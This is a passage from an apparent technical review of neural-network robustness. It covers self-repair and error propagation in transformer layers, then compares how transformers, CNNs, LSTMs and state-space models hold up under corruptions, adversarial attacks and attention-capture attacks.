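Self-repair can restore a missing direct contribution to the answer, but later layers can't do their usual work without the information that early layers supply. Removing an early attention component therefore had a large effect on the output, even though its direct effect was close to zero. This fits Lad and colleagues' finding that deleting the first layer is catastrophic.

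An earlier hypothesis was that dropout causes self-repair. Chinchilla self-repairs despite being trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary, though it may still strengthen the effect in models such as GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda tested self-repair more broadly, removing single heads instead of whole attention layers and replacing factual prompts with ordinary text, including a million tokens of Pythia's training data. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely. When the same head was removed, later components might restore almost none of the lost effect on one token and more than all of it on another, so that the removal improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda doubted that any single mechanism would explain this, and noted, anecdotally, that heads which attend to the previous token or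 continue a repeated pattern don't seem to benefit from repair.

### What normalization restores

Some self-repair requires no response from any head or MLP. The final normalization divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a useful head usually shortens the vector, so the factor falls to a smaller value $S'$ and everything left in the stream gets scaled up. If nothing else changes,

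$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 to it, and $S/S'=1.02$. The first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization alone makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over the tokens on which each head mattered most. They treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to get a usable average.

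Restoring a token's logit doesn't necessarily restore the prediction, however, because the prediction depends on the token's lead over its rivals. In the example, suppose a rival token has a logit of 14 and the head doesn't affect it. The rescaling raises the rival to 14.28 while the right token falls to 14.79, so the lead shrinks from 1 to 0.51. Without the rescaling it would have shrunk to 0.5, so normalization restored 0.29 of the logit but only 0.01 of the lead. This may be one reason why later studies, which measure the gap between two answers, find that normalization matters much less.

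### Releasing opposition or supplying a backup

The late MLPs in the Chinchilla experiment illustrate another mechanism. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$, for a net contribution of $0.3x$. If researchers remove the first component, the second stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. By the definition above, that is a self-repair of $0.7x$, although no other component has taken over the first one's function. Rushing and Nanda traced some of this self-repair to a small number of neurons, the individual units of an MLP. In Llama 7B, the most helpful of 11,008 neurons in the last layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Which neurons helped varied from prompt to prompt.

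Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of opposition explains self-repair in general. They asked four models of seven to nine billion weights whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the true-or-false signal in these neurons by degrees. At $\lambda=1$ the signal is normal, at $\lambda=0$ it is absent, and at $\lambda=-1$ it is the signal for the opposite answer. Over this range, the contribution of a later neuron or other direction $r$ to the right verdict was close to a straight line,

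$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

A direction with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, which opposes the signal in the intact model and opposes it less as the signal weakens. A true spare would instead stay flat while the signal is normal and rise only once it is lost. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 passed the signal on. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted each direction's values halfway between them, with a median error of 9% of the direction's range.

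Counterweights can also partly counteract a false signal, since at $\lambda=-1$ they push the model toward the right verdict. Even with this compensation, giving one or two neurons the opposite signal cut the model's margin for the right verdict by more than half.

The study covers one task, and Ahmad and colleagues picked the 81 directions because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. The 52-to-16 split is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the network. They also found that rescaling by normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. Logits differ from margins, and their intervention also replaces a signal instead of deleting it, so the residual stream need not get shorter.

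Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the sources of repair in prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. Certain heads retrieve the right name, and others, called copy-suppression heads, lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. The study removes some of the retrieval heads and measures the harm $H$ to Mary's lead over John:

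$$H=D-R-B-N.$$

Here $D$ is the contribution the removed heads used to make, $R$ is the suppression released, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of normalization. When ten retrieval heads were removed, GPT-2 XL made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Of this, $R$ supplied 0.32 and $B$ supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for $N$. The suppression heads normally subtract only 0.41 logits, so little suppression was left to release. When 20 or more heads were removed, $B$ was at least twice as large as $R$.

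That wider response could include true backups, further counterweights, or both. When Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads on the same task in a smaller GPT-2, the seven that followed the researchers' straight-line rule were all counterweights. Released opposition therefore explains a good deal of self-repair, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the only explanation.

It is also unclear why training produces self-repair, since models don't normally lose components in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks parts of the network and so favors networks that tolerate damage. Rushing and Nanda suggest that layers successively refine a guess at the next token, so a later layer can do work that an earlier one didn't. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) attributes the Hydra effect to hierarchical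 structure in the training data. None of these explanations gives a reason to expect self-repair to protect against damage chosen by an attacker.

### Less repair in larger models

The ten strongest retrieval heads contribute different amounts in different models, so Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after each had lost the same amount, 0.5 logits. The smallest, with 410 million weights, made up for the whole loss and ended with a slightly larger lead than before. The largest, with 12 billion, was still down 0.38 logits. Part of the reason is that the small model's suppression heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the large one, so they could make up for more of the loss by subtracting less.

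The larger model, with 12 billion parameters, does have protective heads. When the researchers prevented a selected group of heads from responding, the harm rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits (in a test with a loss of about 0.85). Yet the net response of the model's attention heads was only 0.07 logits, possibly because many heads respond and partly cancel one another out.

Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern when they rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits instead of removing the heads. The harm was 55% of the lost contribution in the smallest model and 91% in the largest, with some variation in between.

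Bigger models may tolerate the loss of a layer better mainly because each layer is a smaller share of the model, even if they are worse at repairing a given amount of damage. This would reconcile the Pythia comparison, which holds the damage constant, with the finding of Lad and colleagues that models with more layers tolerate deletions better. The evidence on repair comes from one simple task and only two model families, so it is too early to conclude that bigger models are generally worse at it.

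### How errors travel through the layers

Self-repair concerns a missing contribution, but a part can also supply a wrong one. If a small error $\Delta$ enters a layer that computes $x+f(x)$, it leaves as approximately

$$\Delta+J\Delta,$$

where $J$, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of $f$. The residual connection carries the original error forward unchanged, and the layer's response $J\Delta$ may cancel it, enlarge it or turn it in another direction.

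Baek (2025), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, uses this to bound the effect of rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic. Let $\rho_k$ be the largest factor by which the response of layer $k$ can stretch an error. To a first approximation, the relative error in the final vector is at most

$$\epsilon\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{M_l}{\lVert x_L\rVert}\prod_{k=l+1}^{L}(1+\rho_k).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the precision of the arithmetic, and $\epsilon M_l$ is an upper bound on the error that layer $l$ introduces. Each later layer can multiply that error by up to $1+\rho_k$. In the worst case, where every later layer amplifies the error as much as it can, an error from the first of 32 layers would grow about 19-fold with $\rho=0.1$ throughout.

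Residual connections limit how fast errors compound relative to the signal, but they don't erase them, so the word "damping" overstates the theorem. If $\rho<1$, a layer stretches some directions at most $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ times as much as others. For $\rho=0.1$ the limit is about 1.22, so one layer can't make an error much larger relative to the signal.

For attention, Baek gets a bound of the form

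$$\lVert\tilde A-A\rVert\le C\,\epsilon\,\lVert P\rVert\,\lVert V\rVert_2,$$

again to a first approximation. $A$ is the exact output of a head, $\tilde A$ is the computed one, $P$ holds the attention weights and $V$ the values. The factor $C$ depends on the sizes of the queries, keys and scores, and on how sharply softmax responds to a change in the scores. Softmax is most sensitive when two tokens share the weight equally. When one token has nearly all of it, a small error in a score hardly matters, although a large enough error can still move the weight elsewhere.

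In tests on GPT-2, a risk score based on this theory correlated with the measured error in all 18 runs, and in 17 of them it beat a version that ignored what later layers do to errors. It was only moderately good at ranking the layers by their contribution, with an average rank correlation of 0.36. The theory is for small errors, so it doesn't apply to a weight that a bit flip has made enormous.

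### Correction in ordinary use

Trained layers often cancel part of the previous layer's contribution, even in an undamaged model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this in five of seven model families, where the contributions of neighboring layers had an average cosine similarity of about $-0.2$. The pattern is absent at the start of training and develops gradually. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the contribution often made the next layer add something in the same direction, a very direct form of self-repair.

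A layer corrects errors in some directions but amplifies them in others. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues of the symmetrized Jacobian were negative, so a layer's response opposes an error in most directions. Along the directions that made up most of the previous layer's contribution, the eigenvalues clustered near $-1$ and $0.5$. An eigenvalue of $-1$ cancels a change completely, while one of $0.5$ increases it by 50%.

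A study of misspelled input suggests that layers can correct the previous layer without removing errors that came in with the prompt. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) added typos, scanning errors (OCR noise) and other small corruptions to prompts, then compared each layer's vectors with those for the clean prompt. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2 9B, between a fifth and three fifths of the initial difference had gone by the last layer. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, almost none had, except when the corruption replaced words with homophones. Differences grew more with depth in larger Qwen and Llama models than in smaller ones. Yet the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families all show the correction between neighboring layers that Patrawala and colleagues describe, while the Phi family doesn't.

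A larger difference at the output doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. Under another set of typos, the final difference was several times larger in Llama 3 8B than in Phi-3.5, but Llama still correctly answered 87–90% of the questions it had got right without the typos, compared with 60–72% for Phi. Presumably most of Llama's error lay in directions that didn't affect the answer.

Labiosa and colleagues located the problem in three ways: where the vectors differ most, where restoring the clean vectors rescues the answer, and where a small trained add-on can repair the damage. These are three maps of one failure, not three modes of failure, and they disagree. In the two models where the restoration test was most reliable, restoring clean vectors tended to help least at the layers that differed most. (Neighboring layers are so alike that these correlations rest on only three to five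 effectively independent points.)

The add-ons did the most harm in early and middle layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, an add-on in layers 8–11 lowered accuracy on noisy math problems by 7.8 percentage points, while one in the last four layers raised it by 0.3. The proposed explanation is that an early add-on changes the input to every later layer, even when the prompt is clean. Later layers evidently don't compensate well for this change, even though it was meant to help them.

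### Random errors and aligned ones

A simple calculation shows why redundancy can protect a model against random errors and still fail against a deliberate attack. Suppose each of $L$ layers adds an error of length $\delta$ to a residual stream with $d$ dimensions, and every error reaches the output unchanged. Let $u$ be the direction that separates the right answer from its closest rival. Only the component of the error along $u$ affects which of the two the model chooses.

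If each error points in an independent random direction, its component along $u$ has mean zero and variance $\delta^2/d$. The variances add, so the typical total shift is

$$\delta\sqrt{L/d}.$$

If an attacker points every error along $u$, away from the right answer, the total shift is $L\delta$, which is $\sqrt{Ld}$ times the shift from random errors. With $L=32$ and $d=4096$, as in Llama 3.1 8B, random errors shift the answer by about $0.09\delta$ and aligned ones by $32\delta$, which is 362 times as much. Choosing the right direction accounts for a factor of 64, and keeping the errors from canceling accounts for the remaining 5.7. One aligned error in a single layer shifts the answer 11 times as much as random errors in all 32 layers.

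Now add redundancy by supposing that every layer also contributes $s$ toward the right answer, for a total margin of $Ls$. As a share of this margin, the two shifts are

$$\text{random: }\frac{\delta}{s\sqrt{Ld}},\qquad\text{aligned: }\frac{\delta}{s}.$$

Adding layers that do the same job makes random errors matter less and less. It doesn't help against an attacker who can corrupt every layer, because each added layer increases the damage as fast as it increases the margin.

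The figure of 362 shouldn't be taken as an estimate for real models, because vectors in a trained network don't spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. When Patrawala and colleagues compared contributions drawn independently from neighboring layers, a typical correction was only about three standard deviations from chance. If a typical correction is $-0.2$, one standard deviation is about 0.07, which is roughly the spread expected in 225 dimensions and would lower the ratio to about 85. Chance errors also differ in size, and a single very large one can do serious damage without being aligned with anything.

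The model also leaves out what later layers do to an error. They may cancel it, amplify it, change its direction or pass it to other tokens through attention, and self-repair may restore part of the margin. Real attackers usually can't set the error in every layer freely. The direction $u$ also changes between prompts, so a corrupted weight that pushes toward the wrong answer on one prompt may be harmless on another.

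## Transformers compared with convolutional and recurrent networks

Kumar and Mishra credit redundancy with making Transformers more resilient than older architectures. Layer-deletion experiments give this claim little support, because residual convolutional networks also tolerate losing a layer. Most direct comparisons alter the input rather than the network. For images, the older architecture is the convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters over the picture, so each output of a layer depends on a small neighborhood. For text, it is the recurrent network, which reads tokens in order and carries a running state from one to the next.

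Transformers were more robust in many early comparisons. On images, most of that advantage disappears once the CNN has a modern design and suitable training. There is less evidence on text, and it is older.

### Ways of changing the input

Common corruptions are changes such as noise, blur, fog and compression artifacts. The usual test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 of them to photographs, each at five strengths. Other test sets use unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as paintings and embroidery in ImageNet-R, drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, and images with altered textures in Stylized-ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains unmodified photographs that ResNet-50, a standard CNN, misclassified. Researchers call all of these distribution shifts.

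An adversarial attack instead computes the change from the model. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal L(x,y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $\mathcal L$ the model's loss. Every pixel value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. If each affects the loss equally, then to a first approximation, moving them all in the harmful direction changes the loss about 390 times as much as typical random moves of the same size. The same arithmetic applies to aligned errors in the residual stream.

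The gradient describes the loss only close to $x$, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal L(x_t,y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ back to that limit. AutoAttack, a common benchmark, combines two variants of PGD with two other attacks. An adversarial patch changes only a small region of the image, but can change it a lot. Text has no small pixel changes, so attackers usually substitute words.

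### Early results on images

Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared vision Transformers (ViTs) with ResNets after pretraining both on about 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. With the smallest set, the ViTs did worse on corrupted images than ResNets of comparable size, and larger ViTs did no better. With the largest set, the ViTs did better on most corruptions and gained more from added size. Accuracy on corrupted images largely followed accuracy on clean ones, so part of the ViTs' advantage came from their higher accuracy on clean images.

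The results were different for adversarial attacks, which could change each pixel value by one gray level out of 255. When trained only on the smallest set, the ViTs withstood attacks, particularly PGD, better than ResNets of the same size, even though they did worse on corruptions. With the middle set, ResNets did better under FGSM and ViTs under PGD. With the largest set, bigger models generally did better under FGSM, but the gains under PGD flattened above about 300 million weights.

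Bhojanapalli and colleagues suspect that a ViT's first step, which maps each image patch to a vector, makes a single gradient more useful to an attacker. Image changes computed against one architecture lowered the other's accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. The two architectures are therefore sensitive to different patterns, though they may still be equally easy to attack.

In the same year, Shao and colleagues drew the broader conclusion that Transformers withstand adversarial attacks better and that adding convolutions can make them less robust. Bai and colleagues objected that such studies compared models of different sizes, often a ResNet-50 with 25 million weights and a ViT with 86 million, and trained them differently. This objection applies less to the study by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who included much larger ResNets and used the same pretraining datasets for both architectures.

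### What counts as matching the training

Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a Transformer with 22 million weights. After they trained both for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), ResNet-50 classified 76.9% of clean images correctly and DeiT-S 76.8%. Under AutoAttack, with changes of about a quarter of a gray level, DeiT-S got 22.1% right and ResNet-50 got 17.8%. With changes of four gray levels, both scored zero.

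They then used adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right].$$

The inner maximum finds the attacker's best change $\delta$, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights $\theta$ to resist it. After this training, DeiT-S scored 35.5% under AutoAttack at four gray levels, and ResNet-50 scored 26.4%. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and has a sharp corner at zero. Replacing ReLU with GELU, the smoother function that Transformers use, raised ResNet-50's score to 35.5%, matching DeiT-S.

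Bai and colleagues loosely describe this as giving the CNN a Transformer's training recipe. Changing the activation function closed the gap, but that is a change to the network's design. The Transformer's optimizer made the CNN's adversarial training collapse, and its strong data augmentation made the training unstable. The CNN's recipe lowered DeiT-S's accuracy under PGD by 8.4 points. The experiment is good evidence that self-attention isn't needed for this level of adversarial robustness, but weaker evidence that architecture doesn't matter.

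Differences in training explain why the transformer DeiT-S withstood adversarial patches better than the convolutional ResNet-50. With four patches covering at most a tenth of the image, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%. DeiT-S's training included CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. Adding CutMix to ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy to 49.1%.

### What remains under distribution shift

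The Transformer DeiT-S scored 12.2% on ImageNet-A, a set of unusual images, while the best ResNet-50 that Bai and colleagues could train scored 6.3%. A ResNet-50 trained to imitate DeiT-S's outputs scored only 5.2%. Bai and colleagues concluded that the Transformer's advantage came from its "self-attention-like" architecture.

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, criticized the shortened training because it made DeiT underperform. They kept each model's standard training recipe and included ConvNeXt, a newer CNN with many design choices borrowed from Transformers. Neither architecture was clearly better across their tests. In one test, every training image combined a handwritten digit with a more complex picture, and either half was enough to determine the label. Most models of both kinds relied almost entirely on the digit.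 Their accuracy fell to around 50%, or chance level, when the researchers randomized the digit, but stayed near 100% when they randomized the picture.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a fair comparison. Using the same training recipe for both models holds training constant, but engineers tuned that recipe for one of the architectures. Giving each model its own best recipe is more useful to someone choosing between them, but then the models differ in both architecture and training.

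*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) shares two authors with the study that credited self-attention. It kept the training constant and gave the CNN three features inspired by Transformers: a first layer that cuts the image into patches, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalization layers. All the models below were trained with DeiT's full 300-epoch recipe and need about the same amount of computation. The figures are accuracy in percent, except for ImageNet-C, where they are error scores and lower is better.

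| Model | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 9.9 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 27.7 |
| DeiT-S | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |
| ResNet-DW, a CNN variant | 10.6 | 50.1 | 41.3 | 29.1 |
| ResNet-DW with 16-pixel patches | 17.0 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 32.0 |
| Robust-ResNet, with all three features | 18.6 | 42.3 | 45.9 | 33.0 |

Using patches alone let the CNN variant outperform DeiT-S on three of the four tests, but reduced its accuracy on clean images by 1.2 points. Bai and colleagues were probably right that the advantage came from the architecture, but attention wasn't necessary for it.

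Robustness can also vary between forms of attention. *Your Attention Matters* (2025) reports that standard softmax attention often has high accuracy but loses more accuracy under corruption than doubly stochastic attention, which also fixes the total weight each token receives.

### Word substitutions and recurrent networks

The clearest evidence that Transformers are more robust than an older architecture comes from text. In *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) changed one word per sentence to attack an LSTM (the standard kind of recurrent network), a pretrained BERT, and a three-layer BERT without pretraining. The table gives the share of attacks that changed a model's classification of whether a restaurant or business review was positive. The attacks used 100 reviews that all three models had classified correctly.

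| How the attack chooses the change | LSTM | BERT | BERT without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word replaced at random | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Synonyms from a list | 27% | 6% | 15% |
| Most influential word, replacement found by search | 79% | 52% | 53% |

This is close to a fair test of the survey's claim. A random substitution rarely fooled any of the three models, while substitutions chosen by the search fooled each of them more than half the time. BERT was harder to fool than the other two, but whether the substitution was random or chosen made far more difference than the architecture did.

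Pretraining BERT had little effect on the success rate of the strongest attack but more than halved that of synonym attacks. Without pretraining, BERT was sometimes less robust than the LSTM. One of several attacks guided by attention weights, which replaced the word with the lowest attention score, succeeded on 32% of reviews for the unpretrained BERT and 16% for the LSTM.

Some successful attacks also changed the review's meaning. Hsieh and colleagues asked people to label reviews altered by a version of the search that tries to preserve meaning. The labels matched the original for 68.8% of responses to the attacks on BERT but only 52.1% for the LSTM, about what guessing would give. The attack succeeded 50% of the time against BERT and 78% against the LSTM. Multiplying each rate by the share of matching labels gives roughly 34% for BERT and 41% for the LSTM, which shrinks the gap from 28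 points to about 6. This correction is crude, but it suggests that a good part of the LSTM's apparent weakness came from sensible responses to changes in meaning.

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) found the problem to be much worse in four other word-substitution attacks on BERT, where 96–99% of the attacks analyzed didn't preserve meaning. Valid attacks are probably rarer than the published success rates imply.

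Hsieh and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for expecting attention to be more robust. If a word's vector $x_j$ changes by $\Delta x$, the score that another token $i$ gives it changes by

$$\Delta s_{ij}=x_i^\top W^Q(W^K)^\top\Delta x,$$

and token $i$'s scores for all other words stay the same. Assume that the vectors $x_i$ are spread uniformly over a unit sphere in $d$ dimensions and that $\Delta x$ has length at most $\delta$. Then

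$$\mathbb E\,|\Delta s_{ij}|\le\frac{\lVert W^Q\rVert\,\lVert W^K\rVert\,\delta}{\sqrt d},$$

so most scores barely move when $d$ is large. In a simple recurrent network, by contrast, a changed word alters the state at every later position.

The assumptions are doubtful for a trained model, because its vectors don't spread evenly over all directions and replacing a word need not be a small change. The bound also covers only the scores in one layer. When the researchers measured BERT, the disturbance was confined to a few positions after the first layer but gradually spread to the whole sentence in later layers. It was still smaller than in the LSTM, averaging 56% of the original vectors' length compared with 83%.

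Longer texts give an attacker more combinations of word substitutions to try. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) tested BERT on movie reviews, each with a set of permitted substitutions. For 89.9% of the sets, some combination fooled the model. Random combinations rarely did, and for 90.66% of the sets BERT resisted them more than 90% of the time.

### State-space models

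CNNs and LSTMs are no longer the only alternatives. State-space models such as Mamba read a sequence in order, as recurrent networks do, but update their state linearly:

$$h_t=\bar A h_{t-1}+\bar B x_t,\qquad y_t=C h_t.$$

In Mamba, the input also influences how the update works. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) compared Mamba-based image models with CNNs and Transformers. VMamba had the lowest error on common corruptions among the smallest models. A ViT had the lowest error among the largest, possibly because it had trained on more images.

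Under FGSM with changes of eight gray levels, the largest VMamba and the largest ConvNeXt each kept 51% accuracy. Of the two Transformers, ViT-B kept 24% and Swin-B, which restricts attention to local windows, kept 55%. Under PGD nearly every model fell almost to zero, so the FGSM scores are weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker.

*RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) ranks a ViT first under distribution shift, Mamba second and a Transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention third. The three models ranked in the same order on ordinary images, so the ranking may reflect general accuracy more than robustness.

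Results from adversarial training are also mixed. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained small image classifiers that read one pixel at a time. They conclude that adding attention helps state-space models benefit from adversarial training. With TRADES, a method that penalizes disagreement between predictions for the clean and the altered image, the model with attention scored 37.5% under AutoAttack, and the four without it scored 27–33%. But with standard PGD training, the model with attention scored 25.8%, the lowest of the five. It overfitted, and its accuracy under a PGD test fell from a peak of 40.5% to 30.7% by the end of training.

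### Architecture, scale and training

Transformers and CNNs are more evenly matched among modern adversarially trained models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the following accuracies on 1,000 images, with changes of up to four gray levels.

| Model | Type | Weights (millions) | Clean images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
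| ResNet-101 | CNN | 44.5 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 197.8 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are nearly the same size and trained in similar ways. Under attack they differ by 2.2 points (22 images), a gap that could be due to chance. The two CNNs differ by 17.9 points and the two Transformers by 12.6. Size, design and (for ResNet-101) a shorter training schedule all contribute to those larger gaps, but the table doesn't show how much each one matters.

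These scores cover only small pixel changes. Reznik and colleagues also searched for images that made two of the models disagree confidently, then asked people to choose between the two labels. On images made with a given model, that model's choice matched people's choices only 49–51% of the time, whatever its architecture. The majority choice of other participants matched them 85–87% of the time.

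Architecture may matter more in smaller models. The toolkit *EasyRobust* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained ViT-S/16 beats a ResNet-50 of similar size by 4.3 points under AutoAttack. The ViT also beats an earlier robust Transformer of the same size by 3.7 points, so changing the training can matter almost as much as changing the architecture.

The effect of data is harder to isolate. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on masks, corruptions and other image changes computed without access to the models. It measured how often a change made a model misclassify an image it had got right. On average, this rate fell by 13.4 points with ten times as many weights and by 3.2 points with ten times as much training data. Larger models tended to be trained on more data, so these simple trends don't fully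 separate the effects of size and data. Data quality also mattered. DINOv2, which was trained on a curated collection, had the lowest rate, although some of the other models were trained on over a hundred times as many images.

For images, self-attention probably explains little of the difference in robustness between transformers and CNNs, perhaps a few points under adversarial attack when size and training are similar. Other parts of the architecture matter more. Changing the activation function improved ResNet-50 by nine points, and cutting the image into patches removed most of a CNN's disadvantage on unusual images. For text, transformers may have a real advantage over LSTMs, but its size is uncertain because Hsieh and colleagues used small samples and attacks that could change the text's meaning.

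The survey's claim of robustness "compared to older architectures" therefore holds best against ResNet-50 and the LSTM, and poorly against modern CNNs. None of these experiments shows that redundancy causes the robustness. A model can resist altered inputs because it learned better features or saw similar changes in training, even if it needs every layer.

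## Attacks that redirect attention through the input

The adversarial attacks in the last section use the gradient to raise a model's loss, without targeting any particular mechanism. An attacker can also target attention directly by changing one small part of the input so that tokens elsewhere draw most of their information from it. Redundant layers offer no obvious protection against this, because the model is intact and every head computes as its weights prescribe.

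### How one token captures attention

Take an image Transformer that cuts a picture into 196 patches and adds a class token, an extra token whose final vector determines the label. Each token divides its attention among 197 tokens, including itself. If one key scores $s$ higher than the other 196, and those all score the same, softmax gives it the share

$$p(s)=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+196}.$$

With equal scores, every token gets 0.5%. A lead of 1 raises the share to only 1.4%, but a lead of 5 raises it to 43% and a lead of 8 to 94%. Extra tokens dilute this very slowly. To take half of the attention, the key needs a lead of $\ln 196$, or about 5.3, and among 10,000 other tokens it would need 9.2. (In a trained model the other scores differ, so the key mainly has to beat the highest of them.)

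Let $a_{ij}$ be the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, $v_j$ the value of token $j$, and $z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$ the head's output for token $i$. As the score $s_{ij}$ rises, the output moves at the rate

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial s_{ij}}=a_{ij}\,(v_j-z_i).$$

A captured token therefore does the most damage when its value is far from what the head would otherwise put out.

One altered key can affect every token at once, because the head compares it with every query. Write each query as $q_i=m+r_i$, where $m$ is the average query. If the attacker changes the key by $\Delta k$, its score for token $i$ changes by

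$$\Delta s_i=\frac{m\cdot\Delta k+r_i\cdot\Delta k}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

The $r_i$ term averages to zero, so it raises the score for some queries and lowers it for others. The $m$ term is the same for every query. If the queries cluster around a point far from zero, moving the key toward that point raises its score for nearly all of them. The reassuring bound by Hsieh and colleagues in the last section assumed vectors spread evenly over a sphere, which makes $m$ zero, so it does not cover this case.

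A single transformer layer can spread information from an altered token to every other token's vector, or to every later token's vector if the model generates text. In a convolutional network, each layer spreads the information only as far as its filters reach.

### No fixed limit on sensitivity

A function $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a constant $K$ such that

$$\lVert f(X)-f(X')\rVert\le K\,\lVert X-X'\rVert$$

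for all inputs $X$ and $X'$. The constant limits how far the output can move for each unit of change in the input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no such constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

Their proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $a\,x_ix_j$. If $x_i=0$, all its scores are zero, so its output is the plain average of the $N$ tokens. The rate at which this output changes with $x_i$ is

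$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=a\operatorname{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N)+\frac1N,$$

and the variance has no upper limit. Suppose $a=1$ and there are many other tokens, half of them at 10 and half at $-10$. Moving $x_i$ from 0 to 0.1 then moves its output from 0 to about 7.6. With the others at 100 and $-100$, a move of only 0.01 shifts the output by about 76.

Kim and colleagues point out that bounded inputs restore a limit. Most current models do bound the inputs by normalizing them before each attention layer, but the limit may be too large to guarantee anything. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the known bounds grow with both the length of the sequence and the size of the input. The theorem shows only that the form of dot-product attention can't by itself rule out a large response to a small change. It doesn't show that any particular model is easy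 to attack.

Kim and colleagues also propose L2 attention, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. It scores tokens by the negative squared distance between query and key, and uses the same matrix to produce both. Under the Euclidean norm, its bound grows like $\sqrt N\log N$, which is about 74 for 197 tokens, before multiplying by factors that depend on the weights. Bounds for successive layers also multiply, so the guarantee for a deep model could still be very weak. The paper uses L2 attention to build invertible networks, which need a bound of this kind.

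### Why gradient attacks underuse attention

An altered image patch can affect a head's output through its value, which the head passes on, or through its key, which changes the attention weights. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, compared how much each path contributes to the gradient in several image Transformers. The contribution through the weights was typically about 20 times smaller, so an ordinary gradient attack works mainly through the values, with the weights treated as almost constant. The last layers are an exception; in layer 12 of the smallest ViT, the contribution through the weights was 44% of that through the values.

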